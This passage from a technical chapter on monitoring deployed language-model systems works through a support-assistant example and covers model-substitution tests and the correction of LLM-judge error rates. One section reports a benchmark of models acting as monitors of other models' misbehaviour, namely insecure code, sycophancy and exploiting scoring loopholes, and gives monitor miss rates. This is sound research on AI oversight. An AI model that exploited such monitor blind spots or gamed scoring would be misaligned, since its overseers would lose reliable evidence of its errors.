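Monitoring approaches are rarely tested on live services. Naveed and colleagues found that only nine of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool evaluated it in live production.

A customer may also want to know whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The model tends to repeat the same answer to these questions, right or wrong, while other models tend to give different ones. Across 16 commercial endpoints, the test detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 resellers' endpoints.

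Substitution is harder to detect when the reseller swaps only some of the answers. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) score how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjust for differences that affect all the answers, and count the answers that still stand out. They collected 143,955 responses from real APIs and built mixtures in which a substitute wrote 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected it in one of the other three, which involved long answers from the previous release of the same model. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, so the test can't be used on closed models such as GPT-6.

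When Mei and colleagues substituted one answer in ten in their short-answer trials, an MMD test never detected the change. Gao and colleagues had reported a median detection rate of 77.4% for MMD with only ten samples per prompt. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the altered model wrote every answer and the test compared them with a single known configuration. Mei and colleagues' test had to detect a much smaller share of altered answers while tolerating 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, since honest suppliers choose different settings for randomness, repetition and standing instructions.

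That tolerance is necessary to avoid false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left settings that discourage repetition out of the baseline, their test wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits. Cai, Shi and colleagues had found the same problem with MMD in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). MMD can show a large distance between two copies of one model because they run on different software. Broadening the baseline reduces these errors but makes small changes harder to detect.

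### The boundary with operational monitoring

The operational and behavioural layers overlap when a technical fault changes the content of replies. A workable way to separate them is to call a check operational if software can apply a fixed technical rule to a single request, and behavioural if the check has to compare a pattern of outputs with a baseline.

If a reply breaks off mid-sentence because it hit the token limit, the trace records the stop reason "length", and counting such replies is part of operational monitoring. If the model instead ended the reply early, the trace records a normal stop. No technical rule has failed, and the fault appears only as a shift towards shorter answers.

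Structured output works similarly. The order-lookup tool needs a request in a fixed format, and if the model leaves out a bracket, the software that reads the request reports an operational error. The application may then ask the model to try again. If the second attempt succeeds, the conversation counts as a success, and the problem shows up as a rise in the number of steps. If the request has the right format but contains another customer's order number, neither operational nor behavioural monitoring can establish that it is wrong.

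A request sent to the wrong group of servers is the hardest case, because this operational fault may show up only in the system's behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025, including routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model.

Suppose 16% of the support assistant's requests reach a misconfigured group of servers, where it uses the lookup tool in 45% of conversations instead of 30%. The overall share is 32.4%, well within the shop's alert limits. If each trace records which servers handled the request, the shop can compare the groups and see the difference. An operational check could detect the same fault by comparing the server name with the intended route. One fault can appear in several layers because the layers classify measurements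 rather than faults.

### Change, harm and faulty baselines

A real change in behaviour is not always harmful. Leest and colleagues describe a website where younger users' page visits suddenly drop. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless and temporary. A competitor's sale could have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone could have changed the data format, which an engineer has to fix. The statistical alert is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check campaign dates, error logs and market news to find the cause.

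More sensitive tests run into this problem more often. The log-probability method can detect a single extra training step, a change few customers would notice. One of its 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial difference in how the supplier converted tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

A baseline can also contain the fault. If the shop compares each day with the previous month, then after a month of wrong answers about returns, "30 days" is normal. A monitor that tracks the wording of replies could then raise an alarm when somebody rebuilds the index and the assistant starts answering "14 days". Fang and colleagues' test is designed to measure agreement with a reference model, including on the reference's repeated mistakes, so a model that corrected those mistakes would count as different.

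Baselines that move with the data can also hide slow changes. Suppose tool use rises by one percentage point a week, from 30% to 42% over 12 weeks, and the shop compares 2,000 conversations from each week with 2,000 from the week before. The weekly z-score never exceeds about 0.7, so no alarm goes off. Comparing the last week with the first gives a z-score of 7.9. A fixed baseline would catch this rise but becomes outdated as the shop adds products and tools. The shop could use both, and have someone check a sample of answers before accepting any period as a baseline.

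The same caution applies to systems that block unwanted requests. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber places before and after its AI agents to stop messages outside each agent's job. Uber tracks how often the filter blocks messages. It also tests new rules in "shadow mode", running them on live messages without affecting users, and counts how often their results differ from those of the rules in force. Pal and colleagues warn that neither figure is an error rate.

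If a similar filter at the shop went from blocking 2% of conversations to 4%, it might be stopping a wave of attacks or turning away 2,000 honest customers a day. Disagreements are just as ambiguous. If the old and new rules disagree about 1,000 messages, the old rules could be wrong about any number of them, from none to all. The count also leaves out messages that both sets of rules misjudge.

Measuring the filter's errors requires labelled messages, so the result depends on how people label them. Pal and colleagues tested the filter on messages that combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one, and it blocked 92.2% of them. The share of acceptable messages wrongly blocked across the whole test is 3.6% if these mixed messages should be blocked and 17.1% if they should be allowed, although the filter's decisions are the same in both cases.

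Uber has a stronger model judge each unlabelled live message without seeing the filter's decision. Reviewers then settle the cases where the two disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both can make the same mistake.

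## Semantic monitoring: are the outputs correct?

A checker judges whether an output is correct by comparing it with something else, called the reference. Two checkers with different references can reach opposite verdicts on the same sentence, so a figure such as "7% of answers are wrong" means little unless we know which reference was used.

### Four references for one answer

When a customer asks the support assistant how long they have to return a pair of boots, a checker could use any of four references:

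- The facts, here the returns policy that the shop applies today. An answer that agrees with them is true.
- The retrieved documents. An answer that agrees with the passages the search found is faithful to them.
- The customer's request. An answer about exchanges could be true and faithful without answering the question.
- The shop's rules for the assistant, such as never promising a refund before a person has approved it. An answer that keeps to them is compliant.

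While the search index is stale, the answer "30 days" is faithful to the retrieved passage but false. It also responds to the question and breaks none of the shop's rules. A checker that uses the retrieved passage as its reference would therefore pass all 5,000 of the day's wrong answers about returns. If the model had ignored the passage and correctly guessed "14 days", the same checker would have flagged the answer as unfaithful.

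Researchers who build retrieval systems know this conflict well. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) distinguishes answers that follow the model's training despite the retrieved passage from answers that rely on a flawed passage. Earlier methods reduced the first error but increased the second. *When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes generating text by weighing the user's prompt, the retrieved passages and the model's own memory according to what the user wants. Neither approach would help with the boots, because the new limit isn't in the prompt, the passages or the model's memory. A checker has to look at the policy page itself to find the fault.

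### Right results and permissible routes

An agent's actions can also be right or wrong, and it can reach the right result in a way that isn't permissible. Suppose the shop lets the assistant issue refunds. A customer returns boots that cost 80 dollars, and the assistant refunds 80 dollars. That is the right result, but if the assistant never checked that the parcel had arrived, it will also refund the next customer who has sent nothing back.

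A checker can verify the result by comparing the final state of the order database with the intended one, as the agent benchmark τ-bench does. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) point out in *Catching One in Five* that such a comparison cannot show where an agent's behaviour went wrong. Checking the agent's steps requires the trace and a written statement of which steps it must take, which it must avoid and which have to come first.

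In *Beyond Task Completion*, Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of check on agents that manage simulated cloud servers, running each of three scenarios three times. In one, an agent had to close off a storage area that had exposed sensitive data to the public. It completed the task every time but followed the required order, diagnosis before action, in only 33% of runs. In another, the agent had to cut costs by shutting down underused machines. It never finished because it stopped to ask for permission. A completion score counts that as failure, although asking first may be what the operator wants.

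The researchers also had a language model score the agents from the logs. In the third scenario, where several agents looked for the cause of a slow payment service, the model gave them 100% for completion, safety, memory use and reasoning. Checks against fixed rules showed that the agents had completed the task in 33% of runs and had never consulted the policy before acting. An auditing agent, which tested the other agents and inspected what they did, found some of the skipped steps. The auditing agent cost 96 cents across the scenarios, compared with 6 cents for the simpler model that read the logs.

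Nine runs is a very small sample, and the researchers wrote the required steps themselves. They acknowledge that other sequences of steps may also be valid. A shop can reduce this problem by requiring only the conditions that matter, such as "confirm arrival before refunding", and letting the agent choose its other steps.

### Known answers and fixed rules

The semantic check that takes the fewest resources is to ask the live system questions with known answers on a schedule. The shop's engineers already do this every night with their March test questions. If one of them is about the returns window, it can reveal the stale index on the first night. Asking 200 questions would add only 0.2% to the assistant's traffic.

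But somebody has to keep the answer key up to date. If it still says "30 days", the test passes the outdated reply and will fail the correct one once the index is rebuilt. The method also misses any fault that the questions don't cover. The chapter *Detection, Response, and the Illusion of Control* recommends adding known edge cases. For the shop, one might be a customer who writes on the fourteenth day.

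Software can apply fixed rules to every conversation. A rule extracts a value from the reply and compares it with a record. For example, it might compare the delivery date that the assistant quoted with the date that the order lookup returned. Such a rule takes almost no computing power and always produces the same result for the same reply. It needs an up-to-date record and an answer that software can reduce to a value. A rule that looks for "14 days" would reject "two weeks", which means the same thing, and would accept "14 days, or 30 for shoes" without checking the claim about shoes.

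### Rewordings, sources and outcomes

A consistency check asks the same question in several ways and looks for contradictions. "How long do I have to return boots?" and "Can I send boots back after three weeks?" should get compatible answers. The shop doesn't need to know the right answer, but it has to pay for the extra replies and for a way to compare them. If the assistant answers these questions wrongly 10% of the time at random, there is a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance that at least one of five rewordings gets a wrong answer, which will almost always contradict the others. With the stale index, all five answers give or imply 30 days, so the check finds no contradiction.

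Checks against sources work on one reply at a time. The checker splits the reply into claims and decides whether the source supports each one, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. For example, "You have 30 days, and return postage is free" contains two claims. Checking against the retrieved passages catches claims that misstate them, and checking against the live policy page also catches errors caused by an outdated index. The shop must store its replies, which the default tracing settings don't do. The cost rises with the number of claims. A reply can also pass because everything it says is true, even if it doesn't mention that sale items are excluded.

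Outcomes eventually show whether some answers were correct, without anyone having to read them. The warehouse will reject boots that arrive too late, and if the shop can link the rejected parcel to the earlier conversation, it has found a wrong answer. This evidence takes little effort to collect, but it arrives slowly. A customer who asks on the day the boots arrive can't miss the deadline until day 15, and in 14 days the assistant gives about 70,000 wrong answers about returns. The evidence is also selective, because a wrong answer leaves no trace when the customer keeps the boots or sends them back within a week.

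### Expert review of samples

An expert who knows the shop's policies can assess answers that no rule covers. The main drawback is the time this takes. At three minutes per conversation, reading 200 takes ten hours. In a random sample of that size, reviewers should find about four wrong answers on a normal day and 14 while the index is stale.

If a sample of 200 conversations contains no errors, the true error rate could still be up to about 1.5%. This estimate comes from the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. How much traffic to sample also depends on how quickly the shop needs to know about errors.

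Experts also miss errors. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations with an ordering agent that a coffee brand uses in Singapore. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine, with eight in common. They disagreed on eight other conversations, and in seven of those, one reviewer had missed a real defect. A single reviewer's labels therefore probably understate the number of errors.

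### An imperfect judge

A judge model is a language model that grades outputs. The shop would give it the customer's question, the assistant's reply, the current policy and an instruction to answer "right" or "wrong". It can check far more conversations than the shop's staff can, but it makes mistakes.

Two numbers describe those mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If it reads all 100,000 conversations in a day, the results are:

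| | Normal day | Stale index |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 1,600 | 5,600 |
| Right answers flagged | 4,900 | 4,650 |
| All flags | 6,500 | 10,250 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 55% |

The true error rates are 2% and 7%, but the judge flags 6.5% and 10.25% of answers. The judge passes 95% of right answers, but on a normal day there are 49 right answers for every wrong one, so three in four flags are false alarms.

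If the shop knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can work back to the true rate. The judge's apparent rate is made up of the wrong answers it flags and the right ones it flags by mistake:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

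true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the normal day, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 ÷ 0.75, or 2%. For the stale index, it is 0.0525 ÷ 0.75, or 7%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the same correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They use "sensitivity" for the share of right answers that a judge accepts, so their sensitivity is the specificity used here, and vice versa. In their simulations, the usual 95% confidence interval around a judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while their corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

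The judge's errors also make a change harder to detect. The number of answers needed in each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change, 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With perfect labels, the rates are 2% and 7%, and the shop needs about 270 answers from each period. With the judge, the rates are 6.5% and 10.25%, and the shop needs about 850, because the judge shrinks the difference from 5 percentage points to 3.75 and its false alarms add noise. At average traffic, 850 conversations still take only about 12 minutes to collect.

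### Where the correction breaks down

The shop has to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled. When only 2% of answers are wrong, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 randomly sampled conversations to find 100 wrong answers.

Suppose the shop somehow obtains labels for 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge reads a whole day's traffic. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives an error rate of 2% plus or minus about 5.6 percentage points. That range includes 7%, so the shop can't use the corrected figure to tell a normal day from one with the stale index. If nearly all the labels are used on right answers, where the uncertainty matters most, the margin narrows to about 4 points. If reviewers instead label 200 random conversations and the shop ignores the judge, the margin is about 2 points.

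This agrees with the general result in Lee and colleagues' paper, where a corrected judge has its greatest advantage over human labels alone when about half the answers are wrong. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to have any advantage on one set of human preferences, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier task. For a system that is usually right, human review estimates the error rate better, and a judge is more useful for detecting changes. The judge's false alarm rate hardly matters when the shop compares two days, as long as that rate is the same on both.

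The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new answers as on the labelled ones. This fails in the stale index example if the judge receives the retrieved passages instead of the current policy. It then treats the 5,000 wrong answers about returns as right and flags only 5% of them, the same rate at which it flags correct answers. The total is 1,600 + 250 + 4,650 = 6,500 flags, exactly as on a normal day. The judge's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 26%, but the formula still uses 80%, so it returns an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 7%.

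Changing the model under test can have a similar effect. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scores a judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the correction. A perfect judge scores 1, a useless one scores 0 and the shop's scores 0.75. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one small model and 0.09 on answers from another. When Fiedler applied the error rates measured on one model to both models, a corrected comparison favoured the worse model with high confidence. If the shop replaces the assistant's model, it should measure the judge's error rates again.

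Researchers sometimes have to make this assumption without being able to test it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The judge's measured sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%. The study applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human comments, although it had measured those rates only on pairs involving an AI reviewer. The paper calls the assumption plausible but untested.

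### How reliable judges are

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of other models' misbehaviour, which includes insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, and exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. Its 3,010 cases come in pairs, with one harmful or dishonest response and one acceptable response to a similar task. A monitor's miss rate is the share of bad responses it passes (one minus sensitivity), and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable responses it flags (one minus specificity).

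Models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Yang and colleagues also compared a prompt that asks for a bare verdict with one that requires quoted evidence. For four of the models, the overall results were:

| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
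| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Requiring evidence reduced misses for all four models but increased false alarms for three of them. On Fiedler's measure, those three became worse judges overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.35.

If Gemini had the same error rates on the support assistant's replies, its bare verdicts would produce about 37,000 flags on a normal day, and fewer than 5% of them would be right. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose difficult cases, and checking a returns window against a written policy is easier than spotting a dishonest shortcut. They also focused on models that cost less than 10 dollars per million output tokens, so their results are weak evidence about the most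 capable judges available now.

Training a monitor for the task helped it catch only the kinds of fault it was trained on. After training on insecure code, a small Qwen model went from missing 59% of such code to missing none, but it missed 86% of the coding cases that exploited loopholes. A judge trained on an organisation's past mistakes is likely to miss new kinds of mistake too.

Zhang and colleagues studied a judge built into a working product, the coffee brand's ordering agent. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 defects. The correction formula cannot help here because, with no flags, its numerator cannot be above zero, whatever the true error rate.

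But the judge model had recorded many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. The scoring sheet had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The company was relying on an essentially operational alarm to catch semantic errors. The test conversations came from one agent and deliberately included many difficult exchanges, so the exact detection rate won't apply to other systems.

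In some cases the judge scored badly, no single reply was wrong by itself. One customer asked for the price of a flat white, asked two questions about coffee and then told the agent to confirm the order. Whether the agent confirmed the right thing depends on what it had proposed three turns earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the state of the cart before and after each turn, though they haven't tested this.

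*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends that, in healthcare, judge models screen outputs frequently and people review the flagged cases. It adds that the judges themselves need validation and continuing oversight. People who review only flagged cases never see the errors a judge passes, which at the shop would be 400 a day. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

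### When the judge changes

A judge usually runs on a supplier's servers, so it can change without notice, like the model it grades. Suppose an update lowers the specificity of the shop's judge from 95% to 90% while the assistant stays the same. On a normal day, the judge now flags 11.4% of answers. If the formula still uses the old specificity, it gives an error rate of 8.5%, which looks worse than the problem caused by the stale index.

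Such changes are common, and their direction is hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates in models that score essays. All five changed how severely the models scored, and four clearly changed the agreement measure. It rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 and fell when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced three LLM judges of machine learning research proposals with newer versions. The new Qwen model was mainly more lenient, which users could correct by recalibrating. The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. Recalibration cannot recover the lost differences between scores, so Zhang and Yang advise against using such a judge. If an update changes a judge's ranking of items, they recommend rescoring the old items. They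 found that about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples were enough to distinguish these cases.

Fixed examples can also show whether a rise in flags comes from the system or the judge. *Who Drifted* describes a monitor that gives the judge old, human-labelled answers, called anchors, among the new ones. The anchors are never regenerated, so a fault in the support assistant cannot affect them, and a change in their scores means the judge has changed. The monitor attributes the rise to the judge when the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within a set period after it. This was correct in all 60 test runs with a real change of judge version, and in 110 of 120 runs where the researcher instead made the judge's instructions stricter. The anchors need to be frequent enough to reveal a changed judge before the shop acts on the main alarm.

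### Errors that judges share

A second model is a poor check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the policy says that the 14 days start on delivery, but both the assistant and the judge count them from the day of purchase. The judge will pass every wrong answer that results from this error.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. The researchers then used some models' answers as the key for marking others. These judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as right, and understated the accuracy of stronger models by marking down right answers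 to questions the judges had got wrong.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that asking a judge to solve the problem first helps it identify wrong answers when its own answer is right. When its own answer is wrong, its grading gets worse because it uses that answer as a reference. Giving the judge a written policy is safer where one exists.

An LLM judge can approve a bad answer because it shares the mistake or because it favours its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates these causes by comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from another model. Only the excess counts as self-preference, because the rest may just mean that the question is hard.

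Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges built from five open models, ρ was 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to 10 ÷ 2.85 = 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4. Each of the three was right more than 90% of the time, but they tended to make mistakes on the same items.

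Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel more independent, roughly doubling the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three top models alone. Using another type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and cheaper, faster decision models made errors on the same items, so combining them gained little.

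### The boundary with behavioural monitoring

Confidence calibration belongs in the semantic layer because measuring it requires ground truth, though it is often classed as behavioural. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 900 of every 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Comparing the distribution of confidence scores with last month's is only a behavioural measurement.

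Suppose the support assistant reports an average confidence of 98% and is right 98% of the time. After the index goes stale, it is right only 93% of the time. The retrieved passage still states a clear limit, so the assistant may be as confident as before, in which case a chart of its confidence would show no change. The 5-point gap appears only when someone checks the answers against the current policy.

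Consistency is the opposite case, because *Detection, Response, and the Illusion of Control* lists it under semantic monitoring, but checking it requires no ground truth. The checker does have to interpret the answers, since "14 days" and "two weeks" agree although the words differ. But the shop can measure the share of repeated questions that get compatible answers and compare it with a baseline, without knowing which answers are right. Used this way, consistency is a behavioural measurement.

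If two answers to the same question under the same policy contradict each other, at least one is wrong. So if the shop asks many questions twice and 6% of the pairs contradict each other, at least 3% of the answers are wrong, even if nobody knows which ones. This inference belongs in the semantic layer, and its reference is the rule that contradictory answers cannot both be true. It gives only a minimum error rate, because every answer could be wrong even if all the pairs agreed.

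## Why a system can be healthy at one layer and broken at another

The stale returns policy gives 5,000 customers a day a wrong answer, while every operational and behavioural measurement stays where it was. A lower threshold or a more sensitive test would not help, and the reason applies to any AI system:

1. Each layer uses only part of the evidence.
2. Two situations can match on that part of the evidence and still differ in whether the answers are correct.
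3. An alarm that uses only that part must respond in the same way to both situations.
4. Therefore no threshold on that part can separate them.

Let w be everything true of the system and the world on a given day, M(w) the monitor's readings, and A the rule that turns readings into an alarm. If M(w₁) = M(w₂), then A(M(w₁)) = A(M(w₂)), even if the system's answers are right in w₁ and wrong in w₂.

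Readings vary by chance, so they rarely match exactly on healthy and faulty days. But if they follow the same distribution on both, the alarm is equally likely to go off on either. An alarm with a 5% false alarm rate then catches 5% of the faults, no better than raising alarms at random.

The second premise needs examples, and two invented faults at the shop provide them.

### Shuffled answers and the stale policy

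Suppose a programming error shuffles the support assistant's 100,000 daily replies at random among the customers. Someone who asks about returning boots receives the delivery date of a stranger's lamp. The assistant still wrote every reply in the usual way, so the error doesn't change the refusal rate, word counts, languages or tool calls. Any test that compares today's replies with last month's gives the same result as it would without the error.

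On average, only one of the shop's customers gets their own reply. Some others get a reply meant for someone who asked the same question. If the 70% of conversations without an order lookup divide evenly among 20 policy questions, each question accounts for 3.5% of conversations. The chance that a customer asks one of these questions and receives an answer to it is 0.7 × 0.035, or about 2.5%. The error rate therefore rises from 2% to nearly 98%.

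A monitor can still detect this fault if it keeps each question together with its reply. The shuffle leaves the distribution of questions, P(X), and the distribution of replies, P(Ŷ), unchanged, so monitors that look at them separately miss it, but it greatly changes their joint distribution, P(X, Ŷ). If the shop measures how often a reply is on the same topic as the question, that figure drops sharply within minutes.

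The better monitor also misses the stale policy. On the days before and after the returns window changes, customers ask the same questions, the search finds the same passages and the model writes the same replies. P(X, Ŷ) is unchanged, and so is every other pattern in the traces. This is concept drift, because only the right answers have changed, and the log doesn't contain the right answers. An analyst with complete logs from both days, but no dates, therefore couldn't tell which day's answers were wrong.

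The logs may change later, when customers come back to complain that the warehouse rejected their parcels. Until then, the only evidence of the fault is on the policy page, which is not part of the logs.

### Estimating accuracy without right answers

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this result for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Suppose an analyst knows everything about the past, including the right answers, and the exact distribution of present inputs. Without further assumptions, the analyst can determine an arbitrary classifier's present accuracy only if this information is consistent with just one relation between inputs and right answers. It is usually consistent with many, so every method of estimating accuracy without new labels depends on an assumption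 about what kind of change has happened.

Such methods can still work well when their assumption holds. Garg and colleagues' own method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of past answers below it equals the known past error rate. It then estimates the new error rate as the share of new answers below that threshold. In their tests, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. With the stale index, however, the support assistant may be just as confident as before. If so, 2% of its answers still fall below the threshold, and the method estimates an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 7%.

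*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same observed change can mean two very different things. Its example is a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. If the recorded activity of many users falls, they may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a database operation may have failed to match users to their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before.

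The researchers simulated both causes and tested two existing ways of estimating the model's performance without new labels. Importance weighting assumes that the users have changed, so it gives more weight to past users who resemble the present ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the way data is recorded has changed, so it matches present records to past ones and keeps the old outcomes. The table shows the average error of each method's estimate of the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

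| Actual cause | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed matching | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did better than assuming no change only when its own assumption was true. When both causes were present, assuming no change did better than either method. An engineer could work out which method to trust from a record of whether the matching operation had failed, but not from more data of the same kind.

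### Eight combinations

Each of the three layers can be healthy or broken, and all eight combinations can occur. In this table, a behavioural reading counts as broken when it is outside its baseline, even if the change is harmless.

| Operational | Behavioural | Semantic | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | Healthy | An ordinary day, with 2% of answers wrong |
| Healthy | Healthy | Broken | Nobody rebuilds the search index after the returns policy changes |
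| Healthy | Broken | Healthy | A better prompt halves the length of replies and ends needless refusals, and the answers stay correct |
| Healthy | Broken | Broken | A new model version stops looking up orders and guesses delivery dates |
| Broken | Healthy | Healthy | An overloaded server takes two minutes to return a correct answer, and the customer has already left |
| Broken | Healthy | Broken | The job that rebuilds the index crashes with an error, so the assistant keeps quoting the old policy |
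| Broken | Broken | Healthy | The order database fails, and the assistant correctly says that it can't see the order |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | The order database fails, and the assistant invents delivery dates |

Customers get the same wrong answer about returns whether the rebuild crashes or nobody starts it. The shop's operational monitoring can detect a crash because the crash produces an error, but if nobody starts the rebuild, there is no error to record.

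Wrong answers at the third layer despite healthy readings at the first two are a familiar problem in other systems. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes agents whose database queries run without errors but group the data by the wrong key or leave out a required filter. In an example from *FailureAtlas* (2026), a proxy (a program that passes messages between an application and a model) drops one of the user's messages. The model fills the gap with an invented answer in the correct format, and the web server's success rate is still 100%.

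An alarm at the behavioural layer can also be semantically harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. It examined four datasets, covering hospital readmissions, bank marketing, credit defaults and census records, on which accuracy had not fallen by more than its threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points. Five standard drift detectors all distinguished the new data from the old with scores of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing. The detectors were right that the data had changed, but anyone who took their alarms as evidence of a failing model would have been wrong on all four datasets.

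### The end-to-end argument

The designers of the first computer networks faced a similar problem. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) ask in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* how a program can copy a file from one computer to another without damage. The sending computer reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and the receiving computer reassembles the file and writes it to its disk. Errors can occur at any step.

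A perfectly reliable network would protect the file only in transit. The program would still have to guard against a faulty disk or a mistake in copying data between parts of memory. Saltzer and colleagues therefore recommend a check that covers the whole path. The receiving computer reads the finished copy back from its disk, calculates a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and returns it to the sender. If the copy's checksum doesn't match the original's, the program tries again.

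"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes what happened at MIT when programmers relied on partial checks. The network verified a checksum each time data travelled from one gateway computer to the next, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to find and correct the errors by comparing the files with old printouts.

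A network's delivery receipts have a similar limitation. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed that each message had reached the receiving computer, but this was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the computer had acted on the message. An HTTP success status has much the same limitation.

For the support assistant, the relevant ends are the policy in force and the reply the customer receives. Checking the reply against the live policy page covers the whole path between them, while checking it against the retrieved passage covers only the last part, like a checksum between two gateways. The comparison with file transfer is imperfect because a checksum takes little computation and is nearly certain, whereas judging meaning takes more work and is less reliable.

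Saltzer and colleagues still see a use for lower-level checks, which make failures rarer and quicker to fix. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, and a file of 500 messages less than 1% of the time. The final check would catch these failures, but without lower-level checks the program would spend most of its time starting again. At the shop, operational monitoring similarly detects a database outage so that reviewers don't have to discover it by reading replies.

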